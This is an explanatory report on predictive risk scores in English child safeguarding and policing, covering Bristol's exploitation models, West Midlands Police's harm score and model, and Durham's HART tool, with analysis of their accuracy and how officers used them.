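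The council, however, says the model added up known risk factors in police data, such as intelligence linking a young person to drugs. It says the model did not use predictive analytics, because there was "not yet a clearly defined group" of criminally exploited children to base a model on. Both accounts could be right for different periods, but the list of variables has since gone missing, so nobody can check. If the council's account is right, somebody picked the factors, and there was no agreed group of known cases to test the score against.

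In 2018 researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab objected that the variables in Bristol's scoring could in practice be "proxies for poverty". Two of them, rent arrears and free school meals, measure poverty fairly directly. Including them would improve the scores if exploited children really are poorer than other children, for example because poverty makes children easier to exploit. But the exploited children that professionals find could be poorer even if exploitation were equally common everywhere, because public services see more of poor families. Amy Newcombe, who coordinates a Bristol project for criminally exploited young people, told The Bristol Cable that a young person with "good" data could be missed while the meetings and plans concentrated on high scorers.

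Hurfurt extends the objection to ethnicity, because some minorities are over-represented in mental health interventions. The council told Big Brother Watch that race could not feature in the output because it was not an input, but other predictors can act as proxies for race.

Some of the children in most danger may also have the least information on record. In 2023 researchers from the University of the West of England interviewed police and other professionals for *Evaluation of Operation Topaz*, which the local NHS board, BNSSG ICB, released in 2025. One interviewee said that criminally exploited young people stayed away from hospital even with serious stab wounds, because they expected staff to tell the police. Police records have gaps too. An officer said that colleagues might stop a car with three teenage girls in the back and record nothing about them.

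### From the scores to Operation Topaz

Staff with access to the database, about 450 people according to Hurfurt, saw a child's score from 1 to 100 beside a text summary of the risk factors. School safeguarding leads could see scores through an app. The team also ranked schools by vulnerability, based partly on their pupils' exploitation scores, and the council's early help service used the ranking to allocate social care staff among schools.

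The main police user was Operation Topaz, the force's response to child exploitation since 2016. Avon and Somerset Police's *Our response to release of latest report by the Independent Inquiry* (2022) traces it to the Operation Brooke review. Topaz assigns an engagement officer to a child, often for a year or more, to build trust whether or not the child gives evidence. Its disruption officers pursue the adults. If they cannot prove an offence, they can formally warn an adult to keep away from a child, investigate him for drug supply, or ask licensing officers to look at a business.

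The database automatically sent Topaz a weekly list of children at heightened risk, according to the *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report* from the public inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA). Topaz staff compared it with the flags on their own system to make a "victim list", which they took to a meeting with partner agencies every four weeks. In June 2020 the list of children at heightened risk in the force area had more than 1,000 names.

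Topaz could not have worked with most of them, because it had only six or seven engagement officers even after the force added some in 2021. The order of the list therefore mattered more than the cut-off, and a child wrongly placed near the top could take months of an officer's time from a child further down.

A parallel system, the Topaz Risk Assessment Profile (TRAP), scored adults for their risk of sexually exploiting children. It counted sexual and violent offences, drugs, antisocial behaviour, crimes committed with children, and links to missing people, gangs and trafficking. Officers considered the score and other intelligence before deciding whether to flag someone. The decision to act also drew on the views of an analyst, a researcher, a sergeant and partner agencies. Each week the partners received a list of suspected offenders and the reason each was included.

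In 2019 TRAP identified 510 potential perpetrators, and Topaz reviewed 290 of them and judged that they might be a risk to children. Of those 290, 236 were in Bristol, one of five council areas in the region. More offenders may live there, or the agencies may have looked harder in the city where Operation Brooke took place. Despite the work on inferring social networks, IICSA concluded that none of the forces it examined, including this one, had an accurate picture of the networks exploiting children. A chief superintendent told the inquiry that separating the networks out was "virtually impossible".

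The human checks on TRAP later weakened. By the time of the university's interviews, the posts of Topaz's analyst and intelligence researcher were vacant, and officers said they were working blind. One officer wanted a list of vulnerable children who could move up and down a scale. Insight Bristol had built a similar list five years earlier, so either officers no longer received it or this officer no longer saw it as that kind of list.

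Kent and colleagues suggested that false positives may be tolerable when a flag brings extra protection, but in Bristol the protection itself carried a risk. Children told professionals they were afraid of looking like informers. One professional said armed police had turned up after her service sent Topaz intelligence with a request not to approach the young person alone. That visit followed a human report, but a visit prompted by a score could frighten a child in the same way.

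### How strong was "Very Strong"?

Insight Bristol's 2019 prize entry gives the earliest test results. The team tested the sexual exploitation model on the same children used to train it. The model found 94% of the Barnardo's group, and 69% of the children it flagged belonged to that group. If the group numbered 1,000, the model would have flagged about 1,360 children, of whom 940 were Barnardo's cases and about 420 were not.

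Those 420 would normally count as false positives, but the team counted them as children at risk whom nobody had yet identified. Some of them may have been, though the entry mentions no follow-up. The model could hardly do badly on precision when every flagged child counted as a success, whether or not Barnardo's knew them. The team also added everyone whom Topaz had already marked to make up for the missing 6%, which improves the list but not the model.

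Testing a model on its own training cases inflates the results. This test was also easy because the records ran up to the day a Barnardo's worker started. By then somebody had worried enough about the child to make a referral, and that worry may have left traces in the data. The model was meant to find children before then. Davies recalls that most children with the highest scores already had social workers or family workers, and that most of the output "told you what you already knew".

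In September 2020 the council analysed the model again and rated its precision and recall "Very Strong". The inquiry's report gives no figures for these ratings. In 2021 the council told Big Brother Watch that precision was around 80%, and Hurfurt worked out that about 90 of the 450 children flagged at the time might have been flagged wrongly.

A precision of 80% would be impressive, but it is unclear what counted as a correct flag. The inquiry's report defines precision as how accurately the model found those who "go on to be sexually exploited". But Bristol told the inquiry that the model was "mirroring", meaning it picked out children who resembled known victims and did not predict that anyone would be exploited. If that is right, the 80% may only be the share of flagged children who were already in a known group. A social worker could easily misread it as a child's chance of being abused.

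Also in September 2020, the research body What Works for Children's Social Care published a much harder test. Its researchers spent 18 months with four English councils building models to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would go into care within a year of an assessment. They tested the models on cases they had not used to build them, and set a pass mark in advance (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, *Machine learning in children's services*, 2021). This was an average precision of 0.65 (precision averaged over the possible thresholds), which they thought was still too low for real use. None of the 24 models reached the pass mark. On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong.

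Ten of the models scored above 0.65 on the area under the curve, the measure that Ryland and colleagues used for police tools. The researchers called this an "easy win", because most cases never escalate and the models were good at recognising those. For seven of the eight outcomes, only 2% to 7% of cases escalated. If 50 of 1,000 cases were going to escalate, a model with the trial's average results would flag 25 cases, 10 of them correctly, and miss the other 40 that escalate. Its flags would be eight times as accurate as picking cases at random, but a social worker who took a missing flag as reassurance would be wrong about those 40 children.

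The trial did not include Bristol or try to predict exploitation, so it doesn't show that Bristol's figures were wrong. Bristol also had data from more agencies than most councils did. The difference between 80% and 40% is large, though, and an easier test could explain much of it. Michael Sanders, who ran What Works, told Community Care (*'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*) that anyone who thought such models worked should now publish how well the models performed. IICSA considered both sets of results and advised agencies to use predictive analytics as a supplement at most, never as the principal tool.

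### The switch to police data

Insight Bristol's model could only find children in Bristol, but the force covers five council areas. By 2019 the team had retrained the model on the smaller set of predictors that Bristol and Somerset both recorded, and it acknowledged that this sacrificed some depth. Later the force wanted one model for the whole region. According to the Social Finance review, which Wilding and Burgess obtained, the force's talks with the other councils about sharing data stalled, so it dropped the council data and used only its own. Data-sharing agreements might not have solved the problem, since the university's researchers found that the five councils defined vulnerability to exploitation differently.

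Bristol's staff said that children who should have been on the lists were missing. One wrote that some recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. This is likely because someone who commits several burglaries has many police records, while a recent victim may have only one. The model would have had almost no data left on a child whose troubles showed up at school or at home and never reached the police.

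Another employee spent a lot of time working through the 30 names on a list, emailing people and checking details, and eventually stopped. Precision figures leave out the staff time that false positives take up and the correct names that go unused once staff stop checking a list.

These complaints are testimony, and no test results from before and after the switch have come to light. Staff could tell when a child they knew about was absent, but not how many exploited children both they and the model had missed. Those were the children the project set out to find. Topaz also didn't keep figures that would answer the question. Officers were supposed to record their work on a monthly spreadsheet, but one told the university's researchers that they couldn't remember when they last filled it in. The researchers concluded that it would be difficult to evaluate Topaz's effect on children's health.

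### The Social Finance review

In 2023 the non-profit Social Finance reviewed the database and the models for Bristol and for Somerset Council, which was planning something similar. The review was fairly positive about the database. Child protection staff found it useful, and it could "lead to timelier responses". According to the council's summary, the database also gave a comprehensive view of a family's vulnerability and saved staff significant time.

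The reviewers called the risk scores the "weakest element", for lack of accuracy. The council's web page reports the praise and omits this.

Social Finance also wanted to test the models itself but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the variables. Rob Procter, a professor of social informatics who advised the review, said the builders had not documented the process in nearly enough detail. Elle Pearson, the doctoral researcher, said a single person might be creating the risk models in some cases. If that was so in Bristol, the knowledge could have been lost when one employee left.

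In May 2023 the council shut both exploitation models. The Bristol Cable learned of this through an information request, and its *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* reports the council's reason, that the models were "not fit for operational use". Replies to further requests suggest that neither the council nor the force has records explaining the decision, although public bodies have a general duty to keep records. In a separate case about the database, *Bristol City Council* (2024), the ICO accepted that the council probably held no more information covered by the request, and let it withhold some information on commercial grounds.

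Without the code, the variables or old lists of scores, nobody can identify the children whom the models wrongly flagged or missed.

### Did staff rely on the scores?

Davies, who has since retired, says that any harm was minimal because his staff never relied on the scores: "they didn't understand it and they didn't value it." Some evidence supports him. One employee told Social Finance that they wouldn't cite the database in a meeting because they weren't confident it was accurate enough. Another felt uncomfortable letting the scores guide their work without knowing where the numbers came from.

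The team's earlier account is hard to reconcile with this. Its 2019 prize entry says that key workers took on 243 cases in 2017–18 as a result of the model and other tools, and that the risk scores "played a key role" in directing support to those families. Slides by Davies (2020) record about 5,000 searches of the database a month and list the exploitation models among products that the team aimed to bring into operational use. The searches are weak evidence that staff used the scores, since staff could look up a child's GP or school and ignore the score. The team also had good reason to exaggerate in a prize entry. But if the scores made no difference to anyone's decisions, they did not help direct support to those 243 families.

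Davies may be right about many social workers in the later years, but his reply doesn't cover the police, who received the weekly lists, or the early help managers who used the school rankings. The employee with the 30 names acted on the scores for a while. Davies also told Wilding and Burgess that staff may "see the computer say something" and stop using their own judgement. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, thinks the models seriously affected some young people in the city.

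### What is still running

The database is still in use. Social workers and other council staff see it through an app called the Children and Families View, which shows a family's recent events and which services are involved. A child's lead worker gets automatic emails about a new crime, missing episode or domestic abuse incident. Designated staff in schools see less detail through the Think Family Education app, which the council expects to reach about 130 schools. Workers who doubt a recorded fact in these tools can ring the agency it came from, which they could not do with a risk score.

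Only one predictive model remains in *Insight Bristol Data Process*, Bristol City Council's list of the data it holds. It estimates which pupils will be out of education, employment and training after they finish school. The team trained it on young people who had been in that position for at least six months, starting at age 16 or 17. This outcome is recorded much better than exploitation, because a council can usually find out whether a 17-year-old is at college.

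It is less clear whether TRAP still scores adults. Avon and Somerset Police did not include it among the nine predictive models they listed in June 2025, but TRAP may have been a simple sum of risk factors that the force would not class as a predictive model.

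## How officers use offender scores: studies in two forces

Avon and Somerset Police say their scores only aid professional judgement, and Davies says staff in Bristol took little notice of theirs. There is little research to check either claim against. Babuta's doctoral thesis, *Behavioural Analytics in Policing*, finds that the few published evaluations of such tools deal almost entirely with statistical accuracy and often ignore whether the tools help the people who have to use them. Two studies asked officers directly. Marciniak's took place in the English force he does not name, and the other, which is part of Babuta's thesis, took place in the West Midlands.

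### Seven keen users

In 2018 Marciniak interviewed seven people for about an hour each while they showed him the software: a business intelligence manager, a tasking coordinator, a chief inspector, a detective chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant and two offender managers (officers who supervise known offenders). They came from a list of "power users" that the business intelligence manager supplied. People got onto the list by giving the developers feedback or ranking high in the software's usage logs.

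As in Mark's example earlier, the score is the risk of reoffending multiplied by a harm score. The risk is based on the past two years, but the harm score covers the whole criminal career, so an old offence can change the ranking. Suppose Dean has two recent burglaries, worth 40 points each, and a risk of 0.5. He scores 0.5 × 80 = 40. Colin committed a murder 30 years ago, worth 100 points, and a burglary last year, and his risk is 0.3. He scores 0.3 × 140 = 42, so he ranks above Dean although he is less likely to reoffend. The murder falls outside the tree's two-year window, so it doesn't affect Colin's risk, but it accounts for 30 of his 42 points.

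The force might well want to watch a murderer more closely than a burglar. But 42 is a sensible estimate of the harm to expect from Colin only if his next offence would be as serious as his whole record combined, and his recent record suggests it would be another burglary. Marciniak thinks there needs to be public debate about who sets the weights and whether spent sentences should count.

Officers could see the parts of the score as well as the total, and they used them. They began by filtering the list, for example by area, age or recent release from custody. One offender manager suggested sorting it by a separate recency score, the share of a person's harm score that comes from recent offences. That would put Dean, whose offences are all recent, well above Colin. Officers often already knew the people left at the top. When they didn't, they opened the case files.

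The software sometimes worked as the force hoped. In one case, a neighbour phoned, worried about a young man's threat to his brother, and the officers who attended did not think it was serious. The software gave the case a high score, and a colleague who looked into why found that the young man's history suggested he might stab his brother. The chief inspector then put stronger safeguards in place. The software did not help in another case, in which a woman received threats by post, then notices that someone would kill her, and was later stabbed. It had little to score because nothing earlier on record had pointed to the danger. The neighbourhood sergeant said that street drug use and constant low-level offending in the town centre mattered to residents but seldom produced high scores.

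The interviewees knew only roughly how the force calculated the scores, although the tree is simple and the platform had a spreadsheet explaining it. They trusted a score because it looked plausible when they checked it against the files. That is a reasonable test, but a wrong score for a familiar burglar can also look plausible.

### The woman in the murder inquiry

The chief inspector described a woman who had appeared on the most-wanted list a few weeks before. She was one of more than 20 people police had arrested in a murder inquiry. She was not charged, but the arrest still raised her score. The chief inspector knew of no reason for her to be on the list, checked the records and removed her.

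Her arrest should not have counted, because the score is meant to include only convictions and cases still before the courts. Marciniak treats this as a data error and does not trace its cause. One offender manager pointed out that a single tick box separates a suspect from a witness on the system, but that can't fully explain the error, because a suspect should not count either until charged. Perhaps the software classified an open murder inquiry as a pending case.

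If the woman's risk was 0.3, one wrongly counted murder would have added 30 points to her score, more than Mark's two real burglary convictions are worth. Taking her off the list may not have corrected the underlying record, and Marciniak does not report whether anyone checked the others arrested with her. The chief inspector caught the error because her name was unexpected. The same error might have gone unnoticed if she had been a well-known local offender.

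### Blame, and the pull towards arrest

Officers liked the scores because they were afraid of missing something, but the scores also made them afraid of being blamed for ignoring a warning. The chief inspector imagined an inquiry after a tragedy in which someone asks about the warning on the system, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" At tasking meetings, where officers share out work, anyone who wanted to leave a high scorer alone had to justify it. The chief inspector accepted reasons such as the score coming from "historical stuff" and nothing happening now. Marciniak reports no similar pressure to explain why a low scorer got no attention.

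Even when officers had a reason to act, they lacked the time. The chief inspector said that working with one person takes three to six months, and that a couple of new names would appear before the next meeting. There was no policy on whether to drop the old names for the new ones, so the chief inspector relied on "gut instinct" and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two".

Officers depended on other services to help those one or two with drugs, housing or mental health, and the cuts that had led the force to adopt the scores had also reduced those services. Police can make an arrest or apply for a court order without waiting for a treatment place. Detectives used the scores to decide which outstanding warrants to pursue first, so a man wanted for shoplifting could become a priority because of the rest of his record. A criminal behaviour order bars a person from certain places or activities,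 and breaking one can mean up to five years in prison. The neighbourhood sergeant described an order that kept one man out of the areas where he had been offending, and thought the officer responsible wanted "to see him locked up".

Marciniak worries that a force short of money will become very efficient at arresting its highest scorers but do little to stop them reoffending. The interviews make this believable, but without counts of arrests or referrals they can't show that scores shifted the balance from preventing reoffending towards arrests. A force without scores would have faced the same shortage of drug treatment. The scores did change which offenders police prioritised, which also disadvantages some victims. Two victims of identical burglaries may get different amounts of police effort because one burglar has a longer record.

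### The West Midlands harm score and model

West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham, built two tools for integrated offender management, in which police and probation staff jointly supervise people they judge likely to reoffend. The first is the RFSDi harm score, which stands for recency, frequency, severity, drugs and intelligence. Severity comes from the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights offences using sentencing guidelines. Old offences count for less than recent ones. The score places each person in a harm group, from low to super high.

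The second tool, the IOM model, estimates the chance that someone will move from a lower group into the high or super-high group over the next two years. It therefore predicts a change in the force's own score, which is based partly on intelligence reports. If officers watch a man because the model flagged him, and file reports about his drug use, those reports can help move him into the high group without any new charge, making the model's prediction look correct.

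West Midlands Police's *IOM Model Update* (2020) describes how the force's Data Analytics Lab built the model and then rebuilt it. The first version used all 458,366 observations in the crimes system. The lab then became able to filter out data that national rules on managing police information made ineligible. It also kept only those stop and searches in which officers found something. These changes left about 186,000 observations, so about 60% of the data in the first version was excluded from the second.

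The lab trained the model only on people with a harm score above 50, about 43,000 in all, of whom 8.6% were high harm. The model uses XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The strongest predictors were the time since a person's last crime and their total number of crimes, followed by two measures of how central they were in a network of associates. Tuning the settings further raised the model's average precision only from 0.898 to 0.905.

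The rebuilt model did very well on test cases. Flagging everyone with an estimated chance above 30% gave 83% recall and 79% precision. Raising the threshold to 60% gave 73% recall and 91% precision, and raising it to 90% gave 54% and 98%. A second model predicted what type of crime a person would commit, and the dashboard showed this prediction to officers. It missed fewer than 1% of the test cases involving violence, about two-thirds of those involving sexual crime and 99.5% of those involving firearms. The lab warned against reading much into these results because its sample contained so few firearms and driving offences.

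Five of the model's 50 predictors count crimes in which the person was a suspect, and three count crimes in which the person was the victim. The force's later papers say that the model uses only data about people the force has charged. Both could be true if the lab scored only people who had been charged but also counted crimes in which they were suspects or victims, or if it later dropped these eight predictors. An offender manager reading the later papers would assume that being a suspect without being charged did not affect a person's score.

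### What happened to the precision

Two offender management units, in Dudley and Birmingham West, began a pilot in October 2021. A year later, West Midlands Police's *Internal Evaluation of the RFSDi Harm Score* (2022) compared the model's test results with its results in use, at a threshold of 60%. The false positive rates below are calculated from the evaluation's specificity figures.

| Test | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
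| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When first built | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| In use, everyone classed as high harm, September 2021 to April 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 7% | 0.38 |
| In use, people newly becoming high harm, late 2021 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 11% | 0.005 |
| Early results of another rebuild, 2022 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2% | 0.98 |

Specificity (among people who were not high harm, the share correctly left unflagged) had fallen from 99.7% to 93%, so the false positive rate was more than 20 times as high. The lab, though, wrote that most measures had stayed similar and only precision had fallen considerably. The figures in the second row imply that about 54 in every 1,000 people were high harm. The model found 40 of them and wrongly flagged 66 others. At the original false positive rate, it would have wrongly flagged three.

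The third row is the most important test, because the model is meant to find people before they become high harm. Only 345 people became high harm in the period, and the model had flagged 56% of them, or about 193. Its precision of 0.005 means that it had flagged around 38,000 people in total. The lab fairly objects that the model forecasts two years ahead and the test covered only a couple of months. If people kept becoming high harm at the same rate for two years, and the model still flagged 56% of them, precision would reach about 6%. That is roughly five times better than picking names at random, but far below 96%.

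The lab noticed a jump in January 2022 in the number of people classed as high harm, which it thought might come from changes in the system that supplied the data. The jump can't explain the third test's result, because that test had already ended, though the force had also moved to a new records system, Connect, during 2021. The training data may be part of the explanation. The lab took its high-harm cases from yearly snapshots going back to 2012, and 84% of them date from before November 2018, while practically all the people in the comparison group came from the November 2018 snapshot. Any change in police record-keeping over those years could have helped the model tell the groups apart in testing, but not in live use, where everyone's data carry the same date.

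The figures in the last row, which seem to show a recovery, are inconsistent. With a recall of 82% and a false positive rate of 2%, precision could be 98% only if about half the people tested were high harm. Accuracy would then be about 89%, not the reported 95%, and rounding does not explain the difference.

### Two evaluations of one pilot

In the two units' areas lived 97,643 people with a charge on record, more than 5,000 of them in the medium-high group or above. The units had 39 constables to manage those 5,000, roughly 130 people per constable, so some kind of ranking was unavoidable.

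Babuta's *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score* (2022) draws on interviews and focus groups held in January 2022 with 15 people, from constables to inspectors and data scientists, and on 11 survey responses. By design, it did not assess the model's accuracy. None of the nine constables and sergeants who answered the survey found the harm score or the model useful, or thought the dashboard was better than Corvus, the system it replaced. Both inspectors who answered found the score and the model useful and thought the dashboard was better than Corvus.

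The junior officers had practical complaints. One waited three to five minutes for a single person's record to load. Another found 900 people marked high in one area and did not intend to read through them. Some of the high scorers were in prison. Young people whom a sergeant considered dangerous did not appear among the high scorers, for unclear reasons. The tool also left out suspects whom police had not charged, and it would miss a prolific burglar who moved in from another force's area. After an hour of training on Skype, one sergeant was "as confused as when I started". Babuta cautions that whenever an officer and a score disagreed, nobody could establish which was wrong.

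The inspectors had helped to develop the tool, which probably explains some of their enthusiasm. Their work was also different. One inspector used the scores to find people under 25 who might need supervision, most of whom had no plan. One also said that many people had come off supervision "on the basis of RFSDi". That worried Babuta, since a wrongly low score could lead the force to stop supervising somebody dangerous. The report recommended leaving people already under supervision out of the scoring. The force declined because officers wanted to compare new names on the list with familiar ones.

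Few of the people Babuta spoke to could distinguish the harm score from the model's forecast. The report treats the score purely as a summary of what a person has done, and recommends a warning label only on the forecast. But the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023) describe the harm score as using crime history to help predict future harm. Even without a label, the score is being used as a forecast when an officer relies on it to choose whom to supervise.

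Babuta concluded that there was too little evidence to justify wider use, and that the force had not defined success. The lab's own evaluation, done that autumn, was much more favourable. A member of the lab who had not worked on the model interviewed two inspectors and three sergeants, out of eight people their commanders had suggested. The only constable on the list did not reply.

All five saw some benefit and gave examples. The person ranked third on one list had no supervision because the case was still going through the courts. Another highly ranked man had committed 15 burglaries to steal car keys, all outside Dudley, and the Dudley unit had not known he lived in Dudley. But one of the five had drawn up a list and "got bitten" when the people on it turned out to be in prison. Only the inspectors used the model's forecasts, to find names for neighbourhood teams. The lab recommended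 improving the dashboard and giving it to every unit.

The lab interviewed more senior people, and the later timing of its interviews may matter as much as the interviewees' seniority. One interviewee thought the tool had improved a lot after the first six or seven months. According to the logs, about seven of the 15 people with access used it each month from May to August 2022, and 12 used it in September, when the lab's interviews began.

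### Adding people whom nobody has charged

Officers in both evaluations complained that the harm score left out suspects, and in the lab's evaluation adding them was the most significant change users requested. Only about 7% of residential burglaries and 9% of robberies that year had led to a charge or another positive outcome, so the score left out most of what officers suspected about active offenders. One young person with 18 open investigations did not appear. Victims of domestic abuse often withdraw their support for a case, which leaves a violent partner with a clean score. Officers read the suspect records anyway before deciding whom to supervise, and Babuta doubted that keeping those records out of the app was more ethical, since the force would go on watching the same people without it.

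West Midlands Police's *Update for RFSDi Harm Score* (2024) proposed a new dashboard that includes suspects and drops the predictive model. The number of people with a score would rise from about 332,000 to 854,300. The dashboard would leave out anyone investigators had marked as eliminated, but keep people they had yet to interview, people against whom the evidence was too weak, and suspects under ten, who are below the age of criminal responsibility. The paper is inconsistent about cases past the time limit for prosecution, excluding them in one place and including them in another.

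The lab argued that the distribution of scores would stay much the same. It also told the force's ethics committee that the change would reduce the number of people with the highest scores, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2024) minutes. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the total would grow 2.6-fold, and under the same distribution the highest group would grow equally. For that group to shrink, its share of the total would have to fall by more than 60%.

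In the force that Marciniak studied, the woman in the murder inquiry got a higher score by mistake. The new West Midlands dashboard would count her arrest by design, unless an investigator marked her as eliminated. Two committee members refused to approve the project on ethical grounds, and the committee wanted a check to stop anyone coming under supervision on suspect data alone. The lab said it could highlight such cases. That helps people who have no charges, but does less for someone with one old shoplifting charge and a high score made up mostly of unproven allegations.

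The force planned to test the new dashboard in two units from mid-June 2024, but it is unclear what came of the plan. Replying to an information request about its work in 2025, West Midlands Police listed four machine-learning models in use, but not the offender-management model. One of the four is similar but covers a narrower group, estimating whether people who have stalked or harassed somebody will go on to commit high-harm crimes. The harm score would not be on such a list because it does not use machine learning. As of early December 2026, there was no known public evidence that the force had rolled out either tool to all its units.

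### What "a human decides" covers

Neither study found officers obeying a score. In the unnamed force, officers examined what was behind the scores and sometimes overruled them. In Dudley and Birmingham West, most of the junior officers surveyed ignored the scores. The claim that a human decides is true of both places, but it describes quite different arrangements.

Officers in the first force had the most discretion over people already on their screens. They could decide, for example, that Colin's murder was too old to matter. They were much less likely to consider someone ranked four-hundredth unless a beat officer raised the name, so for that person the ranking was in effect the decision. Checking the files can catch a miscounted arrest, but it can't expose a mistaken link like the one between Mark and the car, because the files come from the same police records as the score. Marciniak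 notes that these officers could do little to change a score except correct errors in the data, whereas probation staff in earlier British and Canadian research adjusted their answers until the score matched their own view.

In the West Midlands, how officers used the scores depended on their rank. A constable with 900 names and a slow program went back to relying on local knowledge. Inspectors took the scores into meetings with probation staff, where a number with "some science behind" it strengthened their case. The decision to stop supervising someone deserves more scrutiny than it got, because officers may not look at that person again until there is a new incident.

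Interviews are better for learning how officers reason than how often they are right. The keen users in Marciniak's study could describe the errors they had caught but not the ones they had missed. They were also describing their own diligence to a visitor, so they may have overstated it. The West Midlands survey has the opposite problem, because officers frustrated by a slow dashboard may call a good score useless. Neither study compared decisions made with and without a score, or followed up the people concerned.

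The West Midlands lab suggested that officers record the harm score in each managed offender's plan, along with the decision to select or deselect that person and the reasons for it. Researchers could then count how often officers departed from the score and see how those cases turned out. The plans would still leave out people whose low scores had kept them off the list. To check those cases, officers would need to review a random sample of low scorers as carefully as they review the top ten.

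## Durham: predicting reoffending in the custody suite

Durham Constabulary, a force in north-east England, tested whether officers judge better than a model, which neither study of offender scores could show. From September 2016, its custody officers made their own forecast about each suspect without seeing the model's, so that researchers could later compare both with arrest records.

Criminologists at the University of Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Durham Constabulary. It graded each arrested person by their predicted offending over the next two years. High risk meant a serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. Moderate risk meant only less serious offending, and low risk meant none.

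### A second chance for the middle grade

Checkpoint was Durham's alternative to prosecution. It offered suspects help with problems such as drug use, homelessness or poor mental health, and those who completed it avoided a conviction. According to the Law Gazette, the force wanted forecasts because the scheme would be wasted on people who were not going to reoffend anyway, and offering it to someone who went on to rape or murder would be a disaster. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a WIRED UK article, reports that officers could therefore offer Checkpoint only to suspects graded moderate, which meant that suspects graded high lost this chance to avoid a criminal record.

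The Law Gazette also reports that fewer than 5% of people on Checkpoint reoffended during the programme. But they were under threat of prosecution at the time, and the figure has no comparison group. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* said in 2018 that a randomised trial was under way among suspects forecast as moderate risk. That trial could show whether Checkpoint worked, but not whether HART chose the right people for it.

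Sources disagree about when HART started. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* dates its development from 2012, and the university says the researchers installed it in mid-2016. Officers could not see its forecasts at first. In spring 2017, ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that the force expected to use it live within two to three months, and by November the BBC's *Police warned about using algorithms to decide who's locked up* described it as launched. Officers probably began to see the forecasts in the second half of 2017, though Kent and colleagues give 2018.

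### How 509 trees vote

HART used a random forest of 509 decision trees, whereas the force that Marciniak studied used a single tree. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a master's thesis by Durham's head of criminal justice, describes how HART worked. The builders started with about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012 and the two years of records that followed each one. They grew each tree from a random sample of those events and a random selection of the 34 predictors. The trees therefore make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when the trees vote.

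Suppose police arrest Mark, the invented burglar. One tree might split first on age and then on the time since the last offence, putting him in a group whose members mostly went on to commit minor offences, so it votes for moderate risk. Another might start from his age at his first offence and vote for high risk. The model gives him the grade with the most votes, even without a majority.

Urwin gives the votes in nine cases from 2013, before HART was in use. In one, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high, so two votes separated low from moderate. In another, 248 voted high and 242 moderate, and police did not arrest that person again within two years. If four of the 248 had voted moderate, the grade would have been moderate, the one that could lead to Checkpoint. An officer who sees only "high" cannot tell this case from one in which 414 trees voted high and a court later convicted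 the man of murder.

Most predictors describe past offending, such as the number of violent offences or the years since the last one. Others are age, gender and the number of intelligence reports that police hold on the person, regardless of their quality. Suspects graded low had fewer than two reports on average, and those graded high had 71. As with the West Midlands model, police attention could therefore raise a grade by itself.

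### Making one mistake cost more

Urwin calls a forecast a "dangerous error" if it turns out too low and a "cautious error" if it turns out too high. The force most wanted to avoid giving a low grade to someone who then committed a serious offence, and it accepted a larger number of cautious errors to do so.

Without such a preference, a model for rare events tends to predict that they will never happen. Urwin cites an American study of people on probation and parole in which a standard regression missed 99.7% of those who went on to commit or attempt murder.

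Suppose 100 people each have a 30% chance of committing a serious offence. Grading them all high produces 70 false positives, and grading none of them high produces 30 false negatives. If both errors are equally bad, the model should grade none of them high. If a false negative is three times as bad, the 30 false negatives count as 90 against 70 false positives, and the model should grade them all high. In general, if a false negative is *c* times as bad as a false positive, the model should grade a person high when the chance of a serious offence exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% when the errors are equally bad and 25% when *c* is three. Urwin presents this adjustment as unique to random forests, but any tool that estimates probabilities can make it by moving its threshold.

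The thesis reports the ratio of errors that resulted but not the weights the builders set. On the data used to build HART, there were 2.2 people graded high who did not reoffend for every person graded low who committed a serious offence. When Urwin ran the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, the ratio was 3.1. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the thesis, and a person arrested twice is counted twice.

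| Grade | Cases | Serious offence within two years | Lesser offence only | No offence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 2,752 | 931 | 1,489 | 332 |
| Moderate | 7,583 | 726 | 4,841 | 2,016 |
| Low | 4,547 | 108 | 865 | 3,574 |
| All | 14,882 | 1,765 | 7,195 | 5,922 |

HART graded 56% more cases as high risk than led to a serious offence. Of the cases graded high risk, 1,489 led only to lesser offending, the kind Checkpoint was meant to address. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the developers' statement that false positives of this kind "have been deliberately made more likely". The suspects disadvantaged by that choice had no say in it.

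In return, only 108 cases graded low led to a serious offence. Urwin concludes that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding this error, which was considered the worst kind. But 88% of all cases led to no serious offence, so the low grade raised that figure by about ten points. The 98% also does not count the 726 serious offences that followed a moderate grade, the only grade that could lead to Checkpoint. Nearly 10% of moderate cases led to a serious offence, compared with 12% of all cases. Checkpoint's other entry rules would have excluded some of these people, but the weighting did most to prevent errors in the low grade, which did not qualify for the scheme.

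A new arrest alone counted as an offence. Urwin examined three of the 108 worst errors. In two of these cases police took no further action, and the third ended in an acquittal.

### The results by grade

| Measure | Estimate from the building data | 2013 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases graded correctly | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Serious offenders graded high (recall) | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| Lesser offenders graded moderate (recall) | 70.2% | 67.3% |
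| Non-offenders graded low (recall) | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| High grades that were right (precision) | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Moderate grades that were right (precision) | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Low grades that were right (precision) | 75.6% | 78.6% |

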